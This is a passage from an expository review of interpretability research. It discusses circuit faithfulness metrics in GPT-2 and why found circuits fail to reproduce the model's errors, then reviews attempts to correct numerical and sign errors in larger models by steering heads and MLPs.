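Faithfulness measures a circuit's average lead, or how strongly it favours the right name, on a scale where 0 is the lead with everything ablated and 1 is the full model's lead. The Edge Pruning circuits score above 1, so on average they favour the right name more strongly than GPT-2 does.

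The model and the circuit can choose only between the two names in the sentence, so when the circuit doesn't reproduce one of GPT-2's errors, it has chosen the right name. The circuit found by hand does so on about 85% of GPT-2's errors, which makes it slightly more accurate than GPT-2. It reproduces only about 15% of the errors, while choosing names at random would reproduce half.

A circuit can reproduce errors about as well as right answers. Zhang and colleagues also studied a small four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions and gets about 35% of prompts wrong. Under mean ablation, an EAP-IG circuit matched only 69.4% of the model's errors and 65.6% of its right answers.

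### How the test changes the score

Faithfulness scores also depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) re-evaluated the hand-found name circuit, which Wang and colleagues had scored at 87%. Ablating connections instead of whole components raised the score substantially, to a median well over 100% in the version closest to the circuit's original description. The score was lower with resample ablation than with mean ablation, and it also fell when the test ignored the token positions at which the circuit uses each head.

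Even the order of averaging and dividing affects the score. Suppose the model's lead is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's leads are 3 and 1. The circuit's average lead is then 2 and the model's is 2.25, which gives a score of 89%. But the separate scores are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged the leads first. Miller and colleagues found that averaging the separate scores gave substantially higher figures. On some prompts the circuit scored tens of thousands of percent, probably because the model's lead was close to zero.

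Separate scores are especially hard to interpret when the model gives a wrong answer. If the model's lead is −0.5, a circuit with a lead of −1 exaggerates the mistake and scores 200%, while a circuit with a lead of 1 gives the right answer and scores −200%. Error agreement avoids this problem because it compares only the answers.

Error agreement also depends on the ablation method. For the hand-found circuit, it was 15.2% under mean ablation, 40.6% under resample ablation and 10.0% under optimal ablation. The higher figure under resample ablation isn't clearly an improvement, because correct agreement fell to 91.2%. Noise that made the circuit's answers closer to a coin toss would also raise error agreement toward 50% and lower correct agreement.

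Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation method partly defines the task a circuit has to perform. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves the signal that makes the model output a name, while zero ablation removes it, so only a circuit tested with zero ablation has to produce that signal. Similarly, mean ablation over many sums could preserve the model's tendency to answer with a number. A circuit tested this way might reproduce a wrong number but could not explain why the model sometimes answers with a word.

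### What the study shows about arithmetic

GPT-2 small is an awkward model for comparing right and wrong numerical answers. Its top choice on the year task is always a valid year, so Zhang and colleagues left that task out. On Huang's sums, it gets everything wrong, so correct agreement would be undefined. (GPT-2 does choose wrong years after "ended … started", but Hanna and colleagues measured how much of the preference for later years the circuit kept there, not whether it chose the same year.)

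The study therefore used subtraction in Llama-3.1 8B, with answers from 0 to 99, each a single token. It left out addition because the model made only seven errors on the addition test set. On subtraction, the model got 56 of 1,000 test prompts wrong. Zhang and colleagues used EAP-IG to find circuits on 17,424 other subtractions, of which the model got 849 (4.9%) wrong. The circuits ranged from 0.1% of the model's connections to all of them. The researchers ablated the connections outside each circuit using activations from the same kind of problem with random numbers.

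Faithfulness averaged 0.9954 over the range of circuit sizes, and its average distance from a perfect 1 was 0.0036. These averages cannot replace the two agreement rates for subtraction, which Zhang and colleagues publish only as curves. Most of the prompts behind the averages are ones the model gets right, and the averaging gives little weight to small circuits. Circuits with between half and all of the connections account for about half of the average, while those with at most 1% account for less than a hundredth of it.

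There are also only 56 errors, so each one changes error agreement by 1.8 percentage points. A measured value of 50% would have a 95% margin of error of about 13 points either way, which is too imprecise to tell similar circuits apart.

One advantage of numbers over the two-name task is that a circuit can give a different wrong answer from the model. Zhang and colleagues recommend also reporting the share of the model's errors on which the circuit gives any wrong answer. Suppose the model makes 56 errors, and the circuit gives the same wrong number on 20, a different wrong number on 12 and the right number on 24. Error agreement is then 36%, but the circuit is wrong on 57% of the model's errors. The 24 right answers suggest that the model's errors on those problems come from outside the circuit. The 12 different wrong answers could mean that the circuit includes part of the source of the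 errors, or that the ablation has damaged its calculation.

### Why circuits lose the errors

Errors might disappear partly because they are rare in the data used to find the circuit, but rarity cannot be the whole explanation. In the name task, GPT-2 erred on only 135 of the 13,000 search prompts, so an algorithm could ignore them with little loss. On a set of difficult science questions, however, Gemma-2 2B got 38.4% of the search prompts wrong, and a circuit with 1% of the model's connections matched 80.3% of its right answers but only 54.4% of its errors.

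Zhang and colleagues also tried making errors count for more in ACDC's search on the name task.

| Search data | Correct agreement | Error agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 9.3% |
| Existing errors given half the total weight | 91.0% | 37.0% |
| 500 different errors and 500 right answers | 91.4% | 44.2% |

Both changes helped the circuit reproduce errors, but they also made it miss many more right answers. On 100,000 prompts with GPT-2's usual error rate, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer right answers. Using more distinct errors worked somewhat better than giving a few errors more weight, which suggests that variety matters too.

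Another possibility is that the model's top choice has only a narrow lead when it is wrong, so even a small difference between the circuit and the model can change the answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired errors with right answers on which the model's top choice had the same lead to within 0.1 logits. They could match 805 of the 884 errors in the name task.

Close calls do not fully explain the gap. If they did, the circuit would lose the matched right answers as often as the errors. Under mean ablation, the hand-found circuit reproduced 94.9% of the matched right answers but only 14.8% of the errors. Matching narrowed the gap only from 84.3 points to 80.1, so where the circuit disagrees with the model, it mostly favours the right name. Matching made more difference to the EAP-IG circuit under resample ablation, where the gap fell from 46.4 points to 21.6.

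On other tasks, close calls explained more of the gap between right answers and errors. For Llama-3.1 8B on the difficult science questions, a circuit with 2% of the connections matched 80.0% of all right answers and 54.9% of the errors. Among right answers with margins similar to those of the errors, it matched only 46.7%, so the gap reversed. For subtraction, only 20 of the 56 errors could be paired with a right answer of similar margin, too few to settle whether close calls explain any gap there.

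The search might also optimise for the wrong thing. All three algorithms minimise the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, including when the model is wrong, so they don't simply look for right answers. But the model answers most prompts in the name task correctly, and KL divergence measures changes in probability rather than whether the top answer stays the same, so a circuit can have a low average divergence and still change the top answer when two answers have similar probabilities.

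*Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by most of the same researchers, tested whether the score itself can favour a worse circuit. They swapped some components of known circuits for others to make many variants, then compared pairs of the same size. For each pair, they checked whether the circuit with the lower KL divergence also behaved more like the model on new prompts under resample ablation. On the name task, the score favoured the worse circuit in 6.1% of pairs when it was also computed with resample ablation, and in 24.7% when it was computed with mean ablation.

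For the year circuit in GPT-2 small, these figures were 4.4% and 6.2%, but under zero ablation the worse circuit got the better score in 53.4% of pairs. In those pairs, its performance was 25.5 percentage points lower on average. Geng and colleagues judged year circuits by how often they chose a later year, not by whether they chose the same year as the model. They always measured behaviour under resample ablation, so part of the increase under zero ablation may come from choosing circuits with one ablation method and judging them with another.

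The replacement values seem to cause some of these wrong choices. Geng and colleagues took 100 pairs in which the score had favoured the worse circuit and restored some of the intact model's signals outside both circuits. For 96 of the pairs, they found a restoration that reversed the preference, and the reversal also held on new prompts.

This is good evidence that faithfulness can mislead a search, but it doesn't directly explain the missing errors. The behavioural measure for names combines right and wrong answers on 100 test prompts. At GPT-2's usual error rate, 100 prompts would contain about one error, so a circuit that missed every error could still score about 99%.

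### Adding back the heads that produce errors

If the circuit lacks the components that cause errors, adding them back should make it repeat the model's errors. Zhang and colleagues tried this with the hand-found circuit, which keeps all of GPT-2's MLPs but only 26 heads, each at one position in the sentence. They searched 3,574 other combinations of head and position, such as head 0.1 at the recipient's name.

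At each step, they used gradients to find promising additions and then tested the best ones by running the circuit. They chose the extension with the highest value of

$$J = A_{\text{err}} - 8\,\max(0,\ \text{loss in } A_{\text{ok}} - 0.005) - \lambda P$$

where $P$ is the average number of added head outputs per prompt and $\lambda$ sets the penalty for adding them. A drop of up to half a percentage point in correct agreement costs nothing, and each further point cancels eight points of error agreement. The search data contained 463 errors, and a separate set with 177 errors helped choose the final extension of 63 head positions.

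On 26,000 held-out prompts, extending the circuit raised error agreement from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered correct agreement from 99.34% to 98.93%. The extended circuit reproduced 137 more of the 225 errors but 106 fewer of the right answers. On another 5,200 fresh prompts, correct agreement fell by 0.85 points, more than the half point the search was meant to allow.

The extended circuit explains GPT-2's errors better because it reproduces more of the model's wrong names. GPT-2 itself is unchanged and still makes the same errors. The extension also increases the number of head positions from 26 to 89, so the explanation is less compact than before.

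Two controls help rule out simpler explanations. Adding random head positions with a similar structure gave error agreement between 17.3% and 41.3%, with a median of 29.3%. So adding almost any heads could account for about a quarter of the improvement, but not the rest. Zhang and colleagues also took the original circuit and added a constant to the wrong name's logit, choosing the constant to give the same correct agreement as the extension. This reproduced only 20.4% of the errors, so a general preference for the repeated name doesn't explain the improvement.

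In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues took the replacement values for ablated components from prompts the model gets wrong. Error agreement rose, but the second control, adding a constant to the wrong name's logit, did at least as well. Without that control, the new replacement values might have seemed to recover the cause of the errors.

The extension also worked under resample ablation, which the search had not used. Error agreement rose from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%, and noise can't easily explain an increase in both.

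### From "bone" to the wrong name

One of the recovered errors occurs after "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to". The right answer is Sara, but GPT-2 small answers Courtney. The original circuit answers Sara, and the extended circuit answers Courtney. Zhang and colleagues trace the difference as follows:

1. Added heads carry information from the word "bone" to later parts of the circuit.
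2. This changes how the S-inhibition heads, which normally steer the model away from the repeated name, use the second "Courtney".
3. Their altered output changes the queries of the name movers, the heads that copy a name into the answer.
4. The name movers attend more to Courtney and copy that name.

The heads that copy the wrong name were already in the original circuit, and they copy the right name on other prompts. They copy Courtney here because the added heads have changed the information that reaches them.

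To test this route, Zhang and colleagues took the changed part of the S-inhibition heads' output from the extended circuit and fed it into the name movers' queries in the original one. The original circuit then gave the wrong name on 120 of the 137 recovered errors. They also replaced what the added heads read from the object with what they would have read from "snack", leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. This restored the right name on 107 of the 137 prompts. 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared when they repeated the replacement but held the S-inhibition heads' outputs fixed. So information about the object influences most of these errors, largely but not entirely through the S-inhibition heads.

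A second route affects how the name movers find the right name. Five added heads in layer 0 change the representation of the recipient's name, which changes the keys that the name movers match against their queries. Feeding only these changed keys into the original circuit reproduced 35 of the 137 errors, while changing the keys at other positions reproduced none.

These interventions show how the additions make the circuit err, but not which property of "bone" matters. They also cover only the recovered errors, and the extended circuit still misses a quarter of the errors in the held-out test. Because all the MLPs were active in both circuits, the experiment cannot show which errors a circuit would lose if it left out MLPs. This matters for numerical errors because the later MLPs do much of the computation in the year task and probably in arithmetic.

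An earlier study also found that the object being given changes how well the circuit works, even though it should not affect who receives it. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) looked for the prompts on which a circuit's predictions differed most from the model's. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts and tested all one million pairs. In the name task, many of the worst cases involved a kiss or a necklace. For example, GPT-2 correctly predicted "Erica", while the circuit's top token was "them". The researchers suspect that components outside the circuit respond to romantic objects, though a basketball also appears among the ten worst cases.

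The year circuit matched the model much better, with the same top choice of year even in its ten worst cases. Most of these cases had late start years such as 1694, which leave few valid answers, and replacement prompts with start years ending in 01. This supports the circuit only as an explanation of right answers.

### A feature that marks failures without causing them

Another approach is to compare the model's internal activity on right and wrong answers and look for whatever differs most. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) did this for GPT-2 small on 300 prompts from the name task. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrote the residual stream at the input to layer 8 as a combination of a few active features out of 24,576.

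The model failed on 61 prompts. Feature 17,491, automatically labeled as relating to cryptographic keys, was on average about 56 times as active on these prompts as on the others. This was because the feature was active almost only when the object in the sentence was "the keys", and the model failed on 42 of the 45 prompts with that object (93.3%), compared with 7.5% of the rest.

This failure rate can't be compared with the 0.9% that Zhang and colleagues found, because the two studies define errors differently. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi counted any first word other than the right name as a failure. If GPT-2 continued "gave the keys to" with "the", it would fail their test, but it would pass the two-name test as long as the right name had a higher logit than the wrong one.

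Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi tested whether the feature disrupts the prediction by confusing house keys with encryption keys. When they removed the feature's contribution at every token position, accuracy on the 45 prompts fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. So the feature alone does not explain the failures, although several features together or something in an earlier layer still might.

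The researchers then repeated the analysis with four other random seeds, each giving a new set of 300 prompts. The model still failed on at least 75% of the prompts about keys every time, but feature 17,491 had the strongest association with failure only in the original run. In each of the other runs, one of three other features ranked first. The word's effect is therefore stable, but which single feature is chosen to represent it depends on the sample.

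The features were not necessary for predicting which prompts would fail. A simple classifier that used the raw residual stream scored 0.929, and one that used the 100 features most strongly associated with failure scored 0.927, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

A study of wrong sums could easily produce the same kind of false lead. If a model often failed on sums containing 7, a feature that responded to that digit would be more active on the failures, whether or not it affected the answer. Comparing right and wrong answers only on sums that contain a 7 would remove this difference, and any feature that was still more active on the failures would be a better candidate for ablation.

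## Whether changing the located component corrects the error

Changing the components found to produce an error may not correct it. The strictest test is to change them and check, on prompts not used to find them, whether this corrects wrong answers without making right answers wrong.

Right answers usually outnumber wrong ones, so even slight damage to them can cancel the benefit. If the model gets a share $e$ of prompts wrong, and the intervention corrects a share $c$ of the errors but breaks a share $b$ of the right answers, accuracy changes by

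$$ec - (1 - e)\,b$$

For example, correcting half the errors of a model with a 5% error rate raises its accuracy by 2.5 percentage points, but making about 2.6% of its right answers wrong would cancel that gain.

An earlier result gave reason to doubt that changing a located component would correct the error. According to *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, Hase and colleagues found in 2023 that causal tracing, a method for locating behaviour inside a model, does not predict where editing the model's weights will succeed.

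The most thorough tests of correcting numerical errors use models with 8 to 72 billion parameters, far larger than any GPT-2. Hanna and colleagues did not test whether changing the year circuit in GPT-2 would correct its errors. The clearest successes in GPT-2 come from tasks without numerical answers.

### Attempts to correct GPT-2

In *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) strengthened attention heads instead of removing them. They used the logit lens to rank heads by how reliably each favours the right answer, then multiplied the outputs of the top heads by a constant between 1.1 and 2.

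Their main task was closing brackets in code. After "print(str(str(123", the model should output three closing brackets, which form a single token. GPT-2 XL had 0% accuracy on prompts that needed three or four brackets. Strengthening ten heads raised this to about 100% for both, and the model still closed one or two brackets correctly. This passes the strict test, but the test was easy because, for each number of brackets, the held-out prompts differed from those used to rank the heads only in the three-digit number.

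The method improved arithmetic much less. With 30 heads strengthened, GPT-2 XL's accuracy stayed at 0% on addition and subtraction and at 17.5% on multiplication. Its accuracy on division rose from 19.66% to 23.66%. Pythia-6.9B's accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.41% to 34.66%.

GPT-2 XL initially scored 0% on both the harder brackets and addition, so it was impossible to tell from accuracy alone which failure could be corrected. On brackets, some heads already favoured the right answer, but other components outweighed them. On addition, there was probably little support for the right answer to strengthen, which fits Baeumel and colleagues' finding that the model got none of 500 larger sums right.

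Strengthening heads that a task needs can lower accuracy. In GPT-2 medium, strengthening ten heads from the ranking was enough to close four brackets almost every time. When Rai and colleagues also strengthened five heads that circuit analysis had found important at earlier token positions, accuracy fell to 4%. Those five heads probably pass on intermediate information, which later components may not be able to use when it is stronger than usual.

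Changing a single head may have too little effect, even when it is the right kind of head. On the name-prediction task in GPT-2 small, *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) replaced head outputs at the last position with outputs from a prompt with the other answer, and counted how often the model switched answers. Replacing the output of the best single head switched the answer 7.3% of the time, and replacing the best pair switched it 46.6% of the time. Replacing three of the four S-inhibition heads together switched it at least 90% of the time.

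Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, gave GPT-2 medium a list of three coloured objects and asked for the colour of one. The model always named one of the three colours, but was right only 49.6% of the time. The researchers then forced four heads to attend only to the two wrong colours, which required knowing the right answer. Three of these heads steer the model away from a repeated name on the name task, and the fourth lowers the logit of whatever it attends to. The intervention raised accuracy to 93.7% and introduced no new mistakes.

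The intervention is not a usable repair because it requires knowing which colours are wrong. But it shows that the rest of the model can pick the right colour once these heads attend to the wrong colours. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information about which object the question names forms too late for the heads to use.

Redirecting head 9.1's attention to the number, while leaving the rest of GPT-2 small unchanged, would be a fairer test on the model's counting errors because it requires knowing only where the number is, not what comes next.

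### One wrong sign in a long calculation

*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* contains the most thorough test on numerical errors, a study of sign errors. A model computing a 4 × 4 determinant may do every multiplication correctly but write a minus where the method requires a plus. In one example, this single wrong token led Qwen-2.5-72B to answer 323 instead of 83. Models also make sign errors in integration by parts, where each use of the formula introduces another minus sign.

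The study covered both tasks in Gemma-3-27B, Mistral-Small-24B, Phi-4-14B, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B. The researchers used 1,000 solutions to choose which layers to target and kept 2,253 others for testing. They fixed their predictions before scoring the test solutions. In each test, they replayed the model's own solution up to the sign and intervened only at the sign.

The logit lens showed that the models selected the sign in late layers. In 70% to 100% of errors with a clear preference, depending on the model and task, the written sign's lead peaked in the last quarter of the layers. Direct logit attribution attributed the choice mostly to late MLPs, and the same layers also produced the correct signs.

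The sweep of single heads in Qwen had corrected no determinant errors, and mean ablation of a head had changed the error margin by at most 0.17. Removing the sign signal from five late MLPs together lowered the margin by 2.52, so the largest effect of any single head was less than 7% of that. Removing the signal also changed 24 of the 147 held-out errors, compared with an average of 2.1 for random sets of five layers.

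None of these MLPs alone lowered the margin by more than 0.46. Their five individual effects therefore add up to at most 2.30, less than their joint effect, which suggests self-repair.

To correct the errors, the researchers used a direction in the residual stream along which the logit of minus rises and that of plus falls. They calculated it from the difference between the two signs' rows in the output matrix. At selected late layers, they replaced the output $h$ with

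$$h - \alpha\,(h \cdot \hat{d})\,\hat{d}$$

where $\hat{d}$ is the direction, with length 1, and $\alpha$ is the dose. Suppose a layer's output has a component of 4 towards minus. A dose of 1 reduces it to 0, and a dose of 3 gives 4 − 12 = −8. The main results use a dose of 3, so the layer doesn't merely stop supporting minus but pushes twice as hard towards plus.

In Llama, this changed 13 of 14 held-out integration errors in which the model had written a minus. In Phi-4, it changed only about 4% of such errors on either task. A random direction of the same size changed 1 of 923 errors across all the models, so simply disturbing the model does not explain the successes.

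### What happened to the right answers

The researchers also applied the same change to correctly written signs. The table combines the discovery and held-out data and gives percentages for determinants first and integration second.

| Model | Wrong minus signs changed | Right minus signs broken | Right plus signs broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 39 / 54 | 59 / 37 | 10 / 0 |
| Mistral | 34 / 76 | 63 / 75 | 79 / 93 |
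| Phi-4 | 3 / 4 | 1 / 0 | 4 / 0 |
| Llama | 35 / 81 | 95 / 100 | 0 / 0 |
| Qwen | 28 / 37 | 42 / 0 | 0 / no cases |

In Llama, the intervention broke nearly all the correct minus signs but none of the correct plus signs, so the direction represents the minus sign rather than an error. On determinants, wrong minus signs would have to outnumber correct ones by about 2.7 to 1 for the intervention to do more good than harm. This ratio is an underestimate, because 9 of the 42 changes to Llama's determinant errors were harmful.

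Qwen's integration results are the exception. The intervention changed 13 of 35 wrong minus signs and none of the correct ones. Perhaps the model was more confident in minus where minus was correct, so the same intervention was too weak to change it. If so, the intervention relies on a difference in confidence and still does not act on the mistake itself.

The researchers also replaced one layer's activation just before the sign with an average from other solutions. An average from correct solutions corrected almost no errors, but an average from wrong solutions could make right answers wrong, as it did for 79 of 107 in Mistral at a dose of 3. It is therefore easier to show that a layer can cause an error than to correct an error by changing that layer.

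A real repair would need a direction that separates wrong minus signs from right ones, which the study did not find. *On Reasoning Correctness Directions* (2026) describes a more general attempt at repair, which steered attention heads along directions associated with correct reasoning. On 256 test problems, one version improved 5 outcomes and worsened 4. Another, which steered 22 heads, improved 3 and worsened 7.

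### Why Phi-4 resisted

Phi-4's errors were the best located by the measure in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, with 97% of determinant errors and 100% of integration errors peaking in the last quarter of the layers. The researchers think these errors resisted correction because of redundancy and large margins. About 15 late MLPs contribute to the sign, so intervening on two leaves the others in place. The median error margin on determinants was 17.8, which makes the wrong sign about 50 million times as likely as the right one.

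The large margin is the better-supported explanation. Ablating all 15 MLPs lowered the margin by only 1.34 on determinants and raised it by 2.23 on integration. If redundancy among these MLPs were the main obstacle, ablating them all should have removed most of the margin. Something outside them must also support the sign or compensate for their removal.

Attention may partly explain the error. Subtracting the direction from the MLPs while also zeroing selected attention heads lowered Phi-4's margin on determinants by 6.70, but changed no answers. Ablating only the head with the largest direct effect, 36.33, had lowered the margin by just 0.46, and that effect disappeared when the researchers repeated the test. Testing heads one at a time would have missed any joint contribution from them.

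"Best located" here means only that the sign's lead peaked late, not that few components produced it. Phi-4's late MLPs contribute fairly evenly, so Phi-4 could count as the worst located of the five by the number of layers involved. The study shows that we cannot infer from a decision's depth whether we can change it, but knowing a more specific location might still help.

The researchers suggest that steering works better on layers that always push towards minus than on layers that strengthen whichever sign is ahead. Llama does not fit this well, because its last layer is the clearest example of strengthening the leading sign, yet Llama had the highest rate of changed integration errors. With only five models, the suggestion remains weak.

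### Correcting "9.8 or 9.11"

*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (Sandoval, 2025) reports a perfect correction, but the evidence for it is much weaker. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrongly calls 9.11 bigger than 9.8 when "Q:" and "A:" mark the question and answer. It answers correctly when the wording is simpler.

Sandoval recorded layer 10's attention output on the wording that worked and inserted it into a run on the wording that failed. The model then answered correctly in all 1,000 trials, and the reverse swap always produced the error. The same swap in layers 9 and 11 did not work. Replacing the output of a whole layer, including its MLP, produced gibberish.

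Sandoval ran the model at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely token, so the 1,000 trials repeat the same calculation and are not independent evidence. The reported confidence interval of 99.7% to 100% therefore does not apply to other numbers. Of the five pairs of decimals that Sandoval tested, only two produced the error. The transplant corrected one of them but failed on the other, 10.9 and 10.11.

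The transplanted output came from a run on the same two numbers, so the output may already have carried information about the answer. A researcher could separate this from an effect of the wording by inserting the output from a correct run on 3.4 and 3.25 into the failing prompt about 9.8 and 9.11. If the model then answered 9.8, the transplant would have corrected how the model compares numbers in that wording, but if it answered 3.4, the transplant would have copied an answer.

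### Whether a head's number can matter

Sandoval also claims that even-numbered heads in layer 10 compare numbers and odd-numbered heads do other work. Supposedly, any eight of the 16 even heads are enough to correct the answer, but seven or fewer are not, and no set of odd heads works.

A head's number is only a label, because the layer adds up its heads' outputs and the order of a sum does not matter. If we swapped head 0 with head 1, head 2 with head 3 and so on, moving each head's weights with it, the model would give exactly the same answers. The heads that had been even would now be odd. (Llama-3.1-8B shares keys and values among groups of four neighbouring heads, but both heads in each pair belong to the same group, so the swap still works.)

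Heads with similar functions are unlikely to be exactly the even-numbered ones by accident, even in a single trained model. If 16 of 32 heads could do the comparison and their numbers were random, the chance would be about 1 in 600 million. An error in how the code selects heads, like the one Huang found in another program, seems much more likely.

The controls do not rule out that the result comes from the code. The head tests that Sandoval describes used sets of only even heads or only odd heads. Sets of four even and four odd heads would show whether parity matters or only the number of heads. A stronger test would shuffle the heads together with their weights and repeat the experiment. A real ability should move with the weights, so if the even-numbered positions still work after the shuffle, the result comes from the code.

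The paper is also inconsistent. Its introduction describes all 32 heads as necessary, but according to later sections only eight are. One figure shows every even head succeeding alone, but a table reports a 0% success rate for single heads. An appendix even lists the "Q:" and "A:" wording as the one that works.

Sandoval reports testing every combination of even heads 50 times. Testing the sets of eight alone would take 643,500 runs, but the paper's stated total is more than 3,000 trials. The transplant may have corrected this one prompt, but the claim about even heads should not guide a search for errors in GPT-2.

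### Heads that both prevent and permit errors

Qu and Gomes (2026) tested far more problems in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility in LLM Math*. They studied word problems that Llama-3.3-70B gets wrong when the text includes an irrelevant clause containing a number.

For each wrong solution, the researchers found the first sentence that used the irrelevant number. They then measured how much each head in layers 23 to 36 raised or lowered the logit of that sentence's first token by attending to the irrelevant clause. On average, 134 heads lowered the logit and 163 raised it. The researchers doubled the heads' outputs on problems the model had failed, and ablated the same heads on 4,752 ordinary problems it had solved.

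| Heads | Failures corrected by doubling | Right answers that survive ablation |
|---|---|---|
| 134 that work against the distraction | 51% | 47% |
| 163 that work towards it | 33% | 6% |
| All 297 | 45% | 2% |
| 135 random heads from other layers | 19% | 98% |

Doubling the 134 heads corrected about half the failures, but doubling random heads corrected 19%, so only about 32 percentage points of the correction clearly depend on which heads were doubled. The random heads all came from outside layers 23 to 36, so they were not matched by layer. The researchers also appear to have chosen the 134 heads using many of the same failures on which they tested the correction.

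Doubling the 163 heads that favour the distraction also corrected a third of the failures, which suggests that these heads do more than cause the error. The measurement covers only one effect of each head, on one token and through one clause, whereas doubling strengthens everything the head does throughout the solution. When Qu and Gomes ablated all 297 heads, 91% of the resulting failures they sampled involved wrong or missing operations, compared with 10% for random heads. So the heads seem to help choose which operations to perform, with or without a distraction.

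A made-up example shows how one head can be involved in both results. The head adds 2 to the logit of the right operation on every problem. Other components add 1 to the logit of a wrong operation, or 3 when the problem contains an irrelevant clause.

| Problem | Change to the head | Right operation | Wrong operation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 2 | 1 | Right |
| Ordinary | Ablated | 0 | 1 | Wrong |
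| With the clause | None | 2 | 3 | Wrong |
| With the clause | Doubled | 4 | 3 | Right |

The head makes the same contribution on both problems. Doubling that contribution corrects the error even though other components cause it, so a successful correction doesn't show that the changed head was the source. Ablating the head makes a right answer wrong because ordinary problems depend on the same contribution.

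To use doubling as a repair, a researcher would also have to apply it to problems that contain a distraction but that the model already solves. If the model failed on 20% of such problems, correcting 51% of those failures would add about 10 percentage points to its accuracy. Making 13% of its right answers wrong would cancel the gain.
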